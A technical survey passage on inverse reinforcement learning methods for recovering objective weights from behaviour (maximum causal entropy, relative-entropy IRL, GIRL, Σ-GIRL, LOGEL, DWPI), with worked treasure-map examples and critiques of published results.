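When an action's outcome is random, a trajectory's probability depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions in τ, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later derived the same model from a Kullback–Leibler divergence, without this heuristic step. The formula still has a serious flaw, because it lets a high return compensate for a low chance of getting it.

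Suppose a submarine can either take 12 units of treasure for certain or enter a current that leads to 20 units half the time and to nothing otherwise, in the same number of steps. Let the treasure entry of θ be 1. In the 2008 model, the probability of each choice is proportional to ½e²⁰ + ½e⁰ for the current and e¹² for the certain treasure, so the pilot enters the current 99.9% of the time. The model also predicts 20 units in almost every episode, although no pilot can get them in more than half.

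This model chooses the certain treasure most often when θ is 0.02, and even then no more than 50.5% of the time. An observer using the model would therefore conclude that a pilot who sensibly avoids the gamble is almost indifferent to treasure. Gleave and Toyer describe a similar case, in which the good outcome has a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of −100, and the model can still favour the gamble if the discount factor is low enough.

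Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solve the problem by measuring only the randomness of the agent's own choices. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given the states and actions so far:

H = E[−Σ log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

No action can then depend on a future state. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains that this condition is necessary because, with random transitions, the most random distribution over complete paths may not be a product of the known transition probabilities and a policy. The change also removes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy", the apparent gain from heading for places where the environment itself is unpredictable.

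In the backward pass, only the treatment of the next state changes:

Causal version: Q(s, a) = θ·r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

2008 version, undiscounted: Q(s, a) = θ·r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

The causal version averages the values of the possible outcomes before exponentiating, so the good outcomes are not inflated. The current then has a value of 10 and the certain treasure 12, so the pilot gambles on the current 12% of the time. The two versions are identical in a deterministic environment.

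The forward pass and the gradient keep their form. The loss is still a maximum over all policies of an expression linear in θ, so it remains convex and any local minimum is global. Gleave and Toyer show that minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood of the actions, provided the demonstrations reflect the true transition probabilities. A short log may not reflect them, so a lucky pilot's average returns can look like evidence of preference.

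Ziebart and colleagues (2010) tested the causal method on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy recordings of an attempt to hover. No cost function made the recorded behaviour optimal, and a maximum-margin method produced a poor controller. The causal method guarantees the same performance as the demonstrations in expectation, and the best controller for its cost function often outperformed them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the principle to very large populations of agents by matching long-run averages instead of totals per episode.

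### Sampling when the sum is too large

Both passes need a table of states and known transition probabilities. In larger problems, importance sampling can estimate the expected returns by drawing trajectories from a convenient policy and reweighting them. A trajectory that is ten times as likely under the model as under the sampling policy counts ten times as much.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the distribution closest to that of a chosen baseline policy, subject to approximately matching the demonstrator's returns. The solution is

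P(τ | θ) = U(τ)T(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where U(τ) is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the baseline and T(τ) is the probability of its transitions. The sampled trajectories contain the same factor T(τ), which cancels in the reweighting. The algorithm therefore never needs to know the transition probabilities.

In a test on a 50-by-50 grid with unreliable moves, a maximum-entropy method that first learned the transition probabilities from samples failed to find the reward for reaching the goal. The relative-entropy method came close to the expert's reward function with 10 demonstrations and 10 randomly sampled trajectories. Both methods did well on a simulated racetrack, where the demonstrations always began on the same line.

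The drawback is that θ now measures preferences relative to the baseline. A baseline that picks each of four moves at random gives an n-step trip a probability of 4⁻ⁿ, so it already penalises every step by ln 4, or 1.39. For the maximum-entropy pilot with θ = (2.2, 7.8), the fit returns (2.2, 6.41), which gives w = 0.255 instead of 0.22. For a noisier pilot with the same w but β = 2, the fit gives w = 0.72. Adding 1.39 back to the second component of θ removes the error, but an analyst has to know that the baseline includes this penalty. The 2020 reanalysis of the 2008 model also suggests an importance-sampling algorithm for fitting that model directly.

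Random sampling is also inefficient, because good trajectories are rare. A submarine that moves at random makes a direct trip to 112 about once in 1.4 million episodes. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improves the sampling policy by repeatedly sampling trajectories, updating the reward estimate and training the policy a little on the new estimate. The paper used neural networks to represent the reward in robot tasks, but the same loop can fit a weighted sum of known objectives.

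Sampling errors can still distort the estimate. If the samples contain only short trips, nothing as good as 112 appears in the estimated Z, and the likelihood can rise without limit as θ grows. Finn and colleagues saw their objective become unbounded in this way with small batches and fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. They also show that leaving out the importance weights, as some earlier work had suggested, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, so more data do not correct it. Even with the weights, a sampled estimate of log Z is too low on average, and the underestimate is largest for values of θ whose highest-reward trajectories the sampler has missed. Both sampling methods also keep the transition probabilities outside the exponential, as the 2008 model does, so they can produce wrong estimates from cautious behaviour in random environments.

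*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses alternating updates of this kind. It infers payment fraudsters' objectives by matching sampled feature averages while updating the reward and the policy in turn.

### Local approximation for continuous control

In continuous control, such as steering, another option is to look only at trajectories close to the demonstration. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the total reward around the recorded actions by a quadratic function, which turns the intractable sum into a Gaussian integral. The log-likelihood becomes

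L(θ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| + constant

where g is the slope of the total reward with respect to the actions and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The likelihood is highest for weights that put the demonstration at the top of a steep peak. No forward solve is necessary. The basic calculation grows with the cube of the path length, and a version that linearises the dynamics grows only in proportion to it.

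Suppose a boat's pilot chooses one speed u, with −(u − 1)² as the fuel objective and −(u − 3)² as the punctuality objective. If the pilot chooses u = 1.5, the slope of the weighted sum is −θ₁ + 3θ₂, which is zero when θ₁ = 3θ₂, so the weight on fuel is 0.75. The approximation is exact here because both objectives are quadratic. As with any perfect record, this one choice cannot determine β.

The method requires only that small changes to the demonstration would not improve it. Levine and Koltun consider this an advantage, because a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly and still choose a poor route. *Diversity in Action* (2020) uses the same approximation for several interacting agents and lists Monte Carlo sampling as an alternative.

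A local approximation can discard the most useful evidence about the weights. In a continuous version of the treasure map, small changes to a direct trip to 112 would still end at 112 and only waste time. The likelihood would therefore reflect the pilot's dislike of delay but not the value of treasure. The range from 1/6 to 1/5 came from the treasures that the pilot passed up, which a local approximation leaves out.

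## Estimates from the gradients of a trained policy

Most maximum-entropy methods need a forward solve or a batch of sampled trajectories for every set of weights they try. If the demonstrator's policy is a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, the weights can be estimated with less computation. Training changes those parameters in whatever direction raises the weighted return, until no small change raises it further. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, therefore look for the weights under which no small change to the observed policy's parameters would raise the weighted return.

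### The zero-gradient condition

Let φ stand for the policy's parameters, and let ∇Vᵢ be the gradient of the return on objective i, which lists how fast that return changes with each parameter. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so a policy that is optimal for w satisfies

w₁∇V₁ + w₂∇V₂ + … + w_k∇V_k = 0

Pirotta and Restelli call their algorithm gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL). With known objectives, it has four steps:

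1. Take the policy's parameters from the program, or fit a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood.
2. Estimate one gradient per objective from the recorded trajectories.
3. Put the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix J, with one row per parameter.
4. Find the w, with non-negative entries that sum to 1, that makes the squared length of Jw as small as possible.

The last step is a convex problem, and no step requires a forward solve, a simulator or the transition probabilities.

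If no w makes the sum zero, GIRL returns the weights that would change the policy least if training continued. Pirotta and Restelli warn that these weights are reliable only when the remaining gradient is below a threshold that depends on the problem. Above that threshold, the best policy for the estimated weights can be arbitrarily different from the demonstrator's.

The objectives also have to affect the policy in distinguishable ways. With more objectives than policy parameters, many weight vectors may fit equally well. If one objective's gradient is a combination of the others' gradients, Pirotta and Restelli drop that objective by giving it zero weight. This zero is the analyst's choice and does not show that the demonstrator was indifferent to the objective.

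### A choice between two trips

On the treasure map, suppose that a policy sails to the treasure worth 116 with probability p and otherwise to the one worth 112. It has a single parameter φ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). Its average return is 112 + 4p units of treasure and −(13 + p) on time, so the two gradients are

∇V₁ = 4p(1 − p) and ∇V₂ = −p(1 − p)

If x is the weight on treasure, the weighted sum of the gradients is p(1 − p)(5x − 1). For every p strictly between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only at x = 0.2, the border between the two weight regions. This estimate is correct for a perfect pilot who mixes the trips.

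Both gradients contain the factor p(1 − p), so they vanish as p approaches 0 or 1, and every x then satisfies the condition. That includes values of x for which the pilot has chosen the worse trip, because the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a test based on second derivatives. Among the rewards that make the gradient vanish, they choose the one that penalises departures from the demonstrator's policy most heavily. They construct their own reward features, but the same rule would work with fixed objectives. For a pilot who always prefers 116 to 112, it would select x = 1, where switching to 112 reduces the reward most. That value is consistent with the pilot's choice, but so are the others in the range from 0.2 to 1.

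### Nearly deterministic policies and entropy bonuses

Training without an entropy bonus tends to produce these uninformative policies. If the true x is 0.25 and only the two trips are available, training drives p towards 1. Suppose it stops at p = 0.999. GIRL then returns 0.2, because it assumes training has finished and treats the small remaining push towards 116 as an error to remove. An analyst should therefore check the size of each objective's gradient as well as that of the weighted sum. If every objective's gradient is close to zero, the good fit is not evidence for any particular w.

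The usual gradient estimators need some randomness, which a fully deterministic policy lacks. Pirotta and Restelli suggest adding Gaussian noise to continuous actions, or using a softmax with an adjustable temperature for discrete ones. On the treasure map, the added noise can determine the estimate. Suppose a pilot always sails to 112, and the analyst replaces 1% of the trips with trips to 92 and another 1% with trips to 116. If the softmax has one parameter per trip, GIRL returns 0.164, just outside the correct range of 1/6 to 1/5. If the analyst fixes the parameter for 112 at zero, which allows exactly the same policies, GIRL returns 0.168, just inside the range. The estimates differ because the squared length of a gradient depends on the policy's parameterization, which matters whenever no w makes the sum exactly zero.

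Many training programs keep policies random on purpose by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable choices. If the bonus is 1/β times the entropy, the condition for a single decision between the two trips becomes

p(1 − p)[(5x − 1) − (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p))] = 0

The second term in the brackets comes from the bonus. These are the estimates with and without it:

| p | Treasure gradient | Time gradient | x, ignoring the bonus | x, with a bonus of β = 10 |
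|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.73 | 0.79 | −0.20 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.200 | 0.292 |

Plain GIRL ignores how often the pilot chooses each trip, while the corrected condition uses these frequencies in the same way as the maximum-entropy model. Plain GIRL's error grows with the bonus. At β = 2, a pilot with x = 0.5 sails to 116 in 95% of episodes, but the uncorrected estimate is still 0.2.

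If the analyst knows the size of the entropy bonus, correcting for it is easy. If not, the analyst can add entropy to J as an extra objective with an unknown weight, provided the policy has enough parameters to separate it from the other objectives. In longer tasks, the extra gradient must match the kind of bonus the training program used, because some programs reward only the randomness of the current action and others also reward future randomness.

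Continuous control suits the method better, because the best action usually shifts smoothly with the weights. In the earlier boat example, a speed of u scores −(u − 1)² on fuel and −(u − 3)² on punctuality. A policy that picks speeds from a Gaussian with mean 1.5 gives a fuel weight of 0.75 whatever the spread, the same weight as the pilot's single choice gave.

### Sampling errors in the gradients

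The usual estimator of a policy gradient multiplies two quantities for each recorded trajectory and averages the products:

∇Vᵢ ≈ average of (Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)) · (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

The sum measures how each parameter affects the log-probability of the recorded actions. Rᵢ is the trajectory's return on objective i. The baseline bᵢ, usually close to the average return, reduces noise without changing the expected result.

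The baseline strongly affects the inferred weights. Suppose the two-trip policy has p = 0.5, but six of ten recorded trips happen to go to 116. Without a baseline, the estimated gradients are 12.4 for treasure and −1.6 for time, which gives x = 0.114. Subtracting the policy's average returns gives the exact gradients, 1 and −0.25, and x = 0.2.

Pirotta and Restelli saw the same effect in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic penalties. They drew 20 random weight vectors for each problem size and generated five datasets for each. In the two-dimensional problem, the error was larger with 1,000 trajectories and no baseline than with 10 trajectories and a baseline. With baselines, accuracy improved steadily as they added data, in problems of up to 20 dimensions.

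A faster version computes w directly from JᵀJ by linear algebra. In a five-dimensional test with 1,000 trajectories, it took about 1.7 seconds, while the iterative search took between 4 minutes and an hour, depending on the gradient estimator.

Fitting the policy from a log adds another source of error. In a one-dimensional regulator, Pirotta and Restelli fitted three kinds of policy to the demonstrations. Estimates improved with more data in most cases, but with a policy built from five Gaussian bumps, one of the three gradient estimators did no better after 1,000 trajectories. On the mountain car task, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the car reached the goal faster with their method than with the competing methods when data were very scarce. With more data, their method ranked in the middle because its learned reward favoured low speeds near the goal.

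Even if the true gradients cancel for some w, noise usually leaves estimated gradients that cancel for none. GIRL treats every entry of J as equally reliable. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, instead model the estimated matrix as the true one plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Their algorithm, Σ-GIRL, looks for the most likely true matrix that has some w with Jw = 0. This reduces to minimising

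(Jw)ᵀ C(w)⁻¹ (Jw)

where J is now the estimated matrix and C(w) is the covariance of the noise in Jw. Parameters with precise gradients therefore count for more than parameters with noisy ones. The price is that the problem is no longer convex in general, and in practice the analyst has to estimate Σ from the same trajectories. If some permitted w already makes the estimated sum exactly zero, as in the two-trip case, the two methods agree.

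Given the true Σ, the expected error in w shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but it can be large when the gradients are small. If the noise comes mainly from chance events in the environment, moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 in the two-trip case requires about 25 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

Ramponi and colleagues compared the methods in a two-dimensional regulator with four equally weighted objectives. The demonstrator's actions had a variance of 0.1 in one direction and 2 in the other, which they chose to show the benefit of modelling noise. Over 100 runs, Σ-GIRL recovered the weights more accurately than GIRL or relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a continuous grid world with three objectives, Σ-GIRL recovered the weights almost exactly from 30 trajectories. GIRL also did well there, so the noise model helps most when some gradients are much noisier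 than others.

### Learning from an agent that is still learning

A converged policy tells the observer that the weighted gradient is zero. While an agent is still learning, each update shows the gradient itself. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that update t changes the parameters by

φₜ₊₁ − φₜ = αₜJₜw

where αₜ is the step size. If the observer knows the parameters and step sizes, w is the only unknown, and ordinary least squares over all the updates gives it in one calculation.

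Gradients can locate the weights within a region, which optimal behaviour alone cannot do. Suppose a learner faces two choices equally often, one between treasures worth 92 and 112 and the other between treasures worth 112 and 116, and initially picks each option with equal probability. The weighted gradients are 0.25(24x − 4) for the first choice and 0.25(5x − 1) for the second. If x is 0.18, they are 0.08 and −0.025. Their ratio is −3.2 whatever the step size, and only x = 0.18 produces that ratio. The choices of a fully trained learner would show only that x lies between 1/6 and 1/5.

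When the observer sees only trajectories, the LOGEL algorithm first fits a policy to the batch recorded at each stage of learning. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and estimating w. More updates reduce some of the error, but errors in the estimated gradients also cause a bias that only more accurate gradients can remove.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli tested LOGEL in a grid world with five kinds of region, averaging over 20 runs. LOGEL recovered the learner's weights from a single update when the gradients were accurate. The estimate took several updates to become accurate with only five short trajectories per stage, and the bias had no visible effect. LOGEL also recovered the weights of learners that did not follow the gradient, including one that used Q-learning, which updates action values instead of policy parameters.

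The assumption about updates can still fail. The first step of Adam, a popular training algorithm, is almost the same size for every parameter. In the example with two choices, the ratio would then be −1, and the observer would infer x = 0.172 for any true x between 1/6 and 1/5.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, had introduced this setting with a different model of learning. Their learner maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and each new policy π₂ is a softmax of the action values of the previous policy π₁. Two successive policies then determine a reward:

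r̄(s, a) = (1/β)[ln π₂(a | s) + γE[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)]]

The expectation is over the next state, and the KL divergence compares the two policies at that state. This reward equals the true one up to potential shaping. If the objectives are known, an analyst could fit r̄ as a weighted sum of them plus a shaping term, which is a linear problem. Jacq and colleagues instead recovered whole reward functions and judged them by how well an observer trained on them performed.

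In a small grid world, they gave the observer 1,000 recorded state–action pairs per update. The observer assumed that each learner made soft improvements, though only the first in this table did:

| Learner | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
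| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The highest possible score was 5.68. The observer beat three of the four learners on average, even though it also assumed an entropy bonus more than twice the true size.

Jacq and colleagues scaled scores on four simulated robot tasks so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook the robot's frequent early falls for something rewarding. LOGEL found a useful reward for Hopper, but its problem was easier because it weighted two hand-chosen features, whereas the earlier method fitted a neural network. Both robot experiments measured only the observer's performance, so neither shows how accurate the recovered weights were.

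*Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the soft-improvement model to several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent infers the others' rewards while improving its own policy, and can use the inferred rewards to predict the others' next updates.

### Stationarity in inverse optimal control

Inverse optimal control, the control-engineering counterpart of these methods, can apply the zero-gradient condition to a recorded path instead of a policy. If the dynamics are known and deterministic, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in each control, such as the throttle at one moment, on the total for each objective. On an optimal path, the weighted sum of these effects is zero for each control at each moment, which gives a set of equations that least squares can combine into an estimate of w. Pirotta and Restelli note that Levine and Koltun's local approximation and a 2013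 method by Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl also use gradient information but require known dynamics, whereas GIRL can estimate its gradients from a log.

The condition needs a correction when the demonstrator reaches a limit. Suppose the boat cannot exceed a speed of 2, and its pilot chooses that speed. The slopes of the two objectives are −2 for fuel and 2 for punctuality, so they cancel when each has a weight of 0.5. But a pilot who put more weight on punctuality would also choose 2, because the boat can't go faster. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, add a non-negative multiplier for the speed limit, which allows the weight on punctuality to be anything from 0.5 to 1.

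## Training a model to predict weights from behaviour

The methods described so far require a new calculation for each demonstrator. An alternative is to simulate many demonstrators with known weights and train a neural network to predict those weights from the simulated behaviour. The trained network can then estimate a new demonstrator's weights. Lu and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI) and revised it in 2024. Nearly all the computation happens in advance, so each estimate takes less than a second.

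### Simulated demonstrators with known weights

DWPI has four steps:

1. Train an agent that can act on any weight vector.
2. Choose a weight vector, let the agent play an episode with it and record the return vector.
3. Add mistakes to some of the episodes.
4. Train a network to predict the weight vector from the return vector.

The agent needs a weight-conditioned policy, which takes a weight vector as an extra input and chooses actions to suit it. On the treasure map, Lu and colleagues train a separate table of action values for each treasure weight, which takes 101 tables at a spacing of 0.01. The same spacing would require about 4.6 million tables for the five objectives in Traffic, so for Traffic and Item Gathering they train a single deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. The network receives a new weight vector at the start of each episode, and training on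 one weight vector also improves its estimates for similar ones. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a weight-conditioned policy where the rewards are unknown. It learns a reward vector from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and each comparison is labelled with the weights under which it holds.

The predictor in step 4 is much smaller than the agent. In 2023 it had three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and training minimised the squared difference between its output and the true weights.

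### Why the estimates fall near midpoints

On the treasure map, the training data pair the same return vector, (112, −13), with x = 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19. The network can give only one answer for this input, and the squared error is smallest if it gives the average. These are the 2023 estimates of x from error-free trips, next to those of two return-matching baselines, the projection method and MWAL:

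| Treasure | Correct range | DWPI | Projection | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 – 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 34 | 0.06 – 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 58 | 0.08 – 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 78 | 0.10 – 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 86 | 0.12 – 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 92 | 0.15 – 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 112 | 0.17 – 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 116 | 0.21 – 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
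| 122 | 0.34 – 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 124 | 0.51 – 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Each of the ten DWPI estimates is within 0.01 of the midpoint of its range, so an analyst who already had the ranges could closely reproduce the estimates by averaging the two ends of each range. The network's output also doesn't show how uncertain each estimate is. The estimate of 0.75 could be wrong by 0.25, but the estimate of 0.08 could be wrong by no more than about 0.01.

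The average that minimises squared error is the Bayesian posterior mean. The distribution of training weights acts as the prior, and the simulated mistakes replace a likelihood formula. DWPI is therefore useful when an analyst can simulate a kind of mistake but can't write down its probability. Its estimates also depend on the units of the objectives, because the prior does. If the analyst divided treasure by 124 and steps by 19 before sampling the weights evenly, the estimate for a trip to the treasure worth 124 would correspond to 0.68 in the original units instead of 0.75.

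In 2024, Lu and colleagues offered a proof that a network can perform this task. The proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. But no function maps return vectors to true weights, because the return vector (112, −13) fits every x from 1/6 to 1/5.

Replacing the true weight with the average weight for each return vector repairs the argument, because this average is a function of the return vector. A policy that is best for two weight vectors is also best for any mixture of them, so for error-free behaviour the average lies in the correct region and counts as correct under the region-based accuracy measure. The theorem still shows only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

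### Two ways of adding mistakes

In 2023, Lu and colleagues worsened the time return in 75% of the training episodes, as if the agent had wasted one or two steps. A trip to 112 could then appear as (112, −14) or (112, −15), still labelled with the original x. From such examples the network can learn not to treat a wasted step as evidence of patience, which was the error made by the program that minimised total violation. DWPI estimated 0.18 for flawed trips to 112, the same as for perfect ones.

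This kind of mistake is easy to handle on the treasure map. No two treasures have the same value, so the network can identify the weight region from the treasure alone and ignore the number of steps.

The 2024 version produces more varied mistakes. The agent ranks its actions by value, keeps only the best few and chooses among them at random, with better actions more likely. Half of the training episodes contain such choices and the other half are optimal. Lu and colleagues argue that a person's second-best or third-best action is a more realistic mistake than random noise. They print the choice rule as

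P(a | s) = exp(−βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(−βQ(s, b))

and set Q to −∞ for the discarded actions.

With a positive β, this formula does the opposite of what the text describes. The exponent for a discarded action becomes +∞, so the rule favours the actions it should exclude. Among the remaining actions, the worst is the most likely. Removing the minus signs or making β negative would make the rule work as described, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

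In the earlier example, the submarine has x = 0.18 and is in the cell directly above 112. If it chooses only between its two best actions, down to 112 and right towards 116, then with β = 5 and the sign corrected it moves down 62% of the time. With the printed sign, it would do so only 38% of the time. With the corrected sign, the probability falls to 56% at x = 0.19, so averages over many flawed episodes can help to locate x within its region.

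When mistakes change the destination, the average weight is also no longer guaranteed to lie in a plausible region. Suppose 90% of simulated pilots whose best trip is to 116 go there, and so do 20% of those whose best trip is to 124. If nobody else goes to 116, the average x among pilots who go there is 0.49. At that weight the best trip is to 122, which isn't the best trip for either group. An estimate of the most probable weight would avoid this problem, but squared-error training doesn't produce one.

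### Accuracy on the treasure map

In the 2023 experiment, DWPI placed all ten error-free trips in the correct region, while projection placed 80% and MWAL 90%. With one or two wasted steps, the reported figures were 100% for DWPI, 90% for projection and 80% for MWAL. The 80% doesn't match MWAL's printed estimates, only seven of which are in range. It missed on 58, 92 and 122, with estimates of 0.005, 0.39 and 0.68. Either the correct figure is 70% or one of these numbers is a misprint.

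One treasure accounts for ten percentage points, so these differences are small. Projection even did better on flawed trips than on perfect ones, which suggests chance played a part.

The baselines' errors on perfect trips also indicate a problem with how they ran. If a forward solve returns exactly the demonstrator's optimal trip, the weights it used must lie in the region where that trip is optimal. For the trip to the treasure worth 78, projection gave a weight of 0.16, which leads to the treasure worth 92 instead, a mismatch of 14 units of treasure and 2 steps. Either the search ended too early or the forward solve had not found the best trip. Lu and colleagues re-implemented both baselines and stopped each one when the difference in returns had converged, which does not require the difference to be zero.

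For the 2024 test, Lu and colleagues used weights 0.01 apart and averaged 100 episodes for each weight, half of them with mistakes. DWPI again scored 100%, which they report as 20% higher than projection and 42% higher than MWAL. The baselines did best on treasures 122 and 124, which have the widest regions of the ten. But the test used the same grid of weights as the training data, so it did not show how DWPI handles weights between grid points.

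### Traffic and Item Gathering

The larger environments are a harder test, because several objectives can explain the same behaviour. One demonstrator in the 2023 Traffic experiment always took the safest route to the two items, however long it was. These are its true and estimated weights:

| | Steps | Items | Stepping on the road | Collisions | Hitting walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
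| DWPI | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MWAL | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DWPI's estimates were the closest to the true weights. Averaged over four styles of behaviour, their squared error was 98% lower than projection's and 99.8% lower than MWAL's. DWPI's gap in utility was 61% smaller than projection's.

DWPI's estimates of the weight on hitting walls suggest that some of this accuracy came from the choice of training weights. A competent agent avoids walls whatever their weight, because hitting one also wastes a step. Its returns therefore contain almost no information about that weight. If the training weights had been uniform over all possible weights, the average weight on walls would have stayed at about 0.2, the value for five equally weighted objectives. DWPI's estimates were instead between 0.00 and 0.04, close to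 the true value of 0.01 in all four styles. The training weights therefore probably covered a narrower range that resembled the test cases, and estimates for a demonstrator outside that range could be much worse.

The likely reason MWAL collapses onto a single objective is that the update Lu and colleagues print uses the raw difference in returns, without the scaling that Syed and Schapire introduced to prevent large jumps. With five objectives and 100 planned forward solves, if the learner takes 20 more steps than the demonstrator, one update multiplies the weight on steps by 27. A difference of two items changes the weight on items by a factor of at most 1.4. The step count can therefore dominate the estimate even if it matters little to the demonstrator.

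In Item Gathering, an agent collects green, red and yellow items while another agent looks only for red ones. The 2023 experiment kept all the weights non-negative and used a separate flag to tell the agent whether it liked or disliked the other's success. The competitive and cooperative demonstrators therefore had identical weights and differed only in the flag. DWPI recovered the competitive demonstrator's weights almost perfectly, but did less well on the other three, as the weight on red items shows:

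| Demonstrator | True weight on red | DWPI, optimal episodes | DWPI, wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Cooperative | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fair | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Generous | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The network gave almost the same answer for all three demonstrators who welcomed the other agent's success, including on the objectives not shown here. A squared-error predictor behaves this way when it cannot distinguish between cases. The paper is also inconsistent about the generous demonstrator's true weight on red items, which is zero in the demonstrator's description but 0.11 in the results table. If zero is correct, the estimate from optimal episodes is much less accurate than it appears.

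In 2024, Lu and colleagues returned to signed weights, setting the weight on the rival's success to −20 in the competitive case. They report that DWPI recovered the negative weight and projection did not. MWAL cannot recover a negative weight if it starts from positive weights, because it only multiplies them by positive numbers. This time they measured error as the squared difference in returns. DWPI's error was 95% lower than projection's and 98% lower than MWAL's in Traffic, and about 75% lower than either in Item Gathering.

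In the comparison of return vectors with visit counts, one of the five Traffic runs that used return vectors was an outlier. The paper's closing discussion states that return vectors were more effective in all three environments, but visit counts did better in its Traffic results.

In all these experiments, both the training and test episodes came from trained weight-conditioned agents that made the same types of mistake. The results show that a network can learn to infer the weights behind behaviour generated by a known simulator. If the agent follows its weights imperfectly, the network learns those imperfections too, and predictions that rely on them count as correct when a similar agent supplies the test data.

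### Where the time savings come from

DWPI took less time than both baselines in every environment, even including the time to train the agent and the predictor. The table gives the reduction in computing time:

| Environment | 2023, vs projection | 2023, vs MWAL | 2024, vs projection | 2024, vs MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure map | 77% | 71% | 95% | 88% |
| Traffic | 16% | 16% | 88% | 68% |
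| Item Gathering | 31% | 29% | 82% | 50% |

The advantage grows with the number of demonstrators, since DWPI pays its training cost only once.

But the baselines don't have to train a new agent for every set of weights they try. They can use a weight-conditioned agent as their forward solver, so that each solve takes a few episodes instead of a training run. Projection and MWAL would then get most of the saving too. The comparison therefore mainly shows the benefit of training one agent for all weights, and is weaker evidence on whether a predictor is better than a search.

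### A washing machine and three simulated users

Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management*, applied DWPI to a household that runs a washing machine every day. Running it between midnight and 7 a.m. earns a comfort reward, because the clothes are then ready in the morning. Running it in the middle of the day can save money, because the house produces its own renewable energy. The electricity prices and household loads are real data, but the users are simulated and follow fixed rules:

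| User's rule | Running times | Estimated weight on cost | Estimated weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always maximise comfort | 2–4 a.m. | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Always save money | 10–11 a.m. and 2–3 p.m. | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Mixture | 6–7 a.m. and 10–11 a.m. | 0.44 | 0.56 |

These rules have no true weights, so Lu and colleagues can only judge whether the estimates look reasonable, which they do. The first user cares only about comfort, but the model estimates their comfort weight at 0.74. Squared-error training would produce a value like this if all comfort weights above about one half led to the same behaviour, as they do for the trip to 124. The estimated cost weight of 0.26 is therefore weak evidence that this user cares about money.

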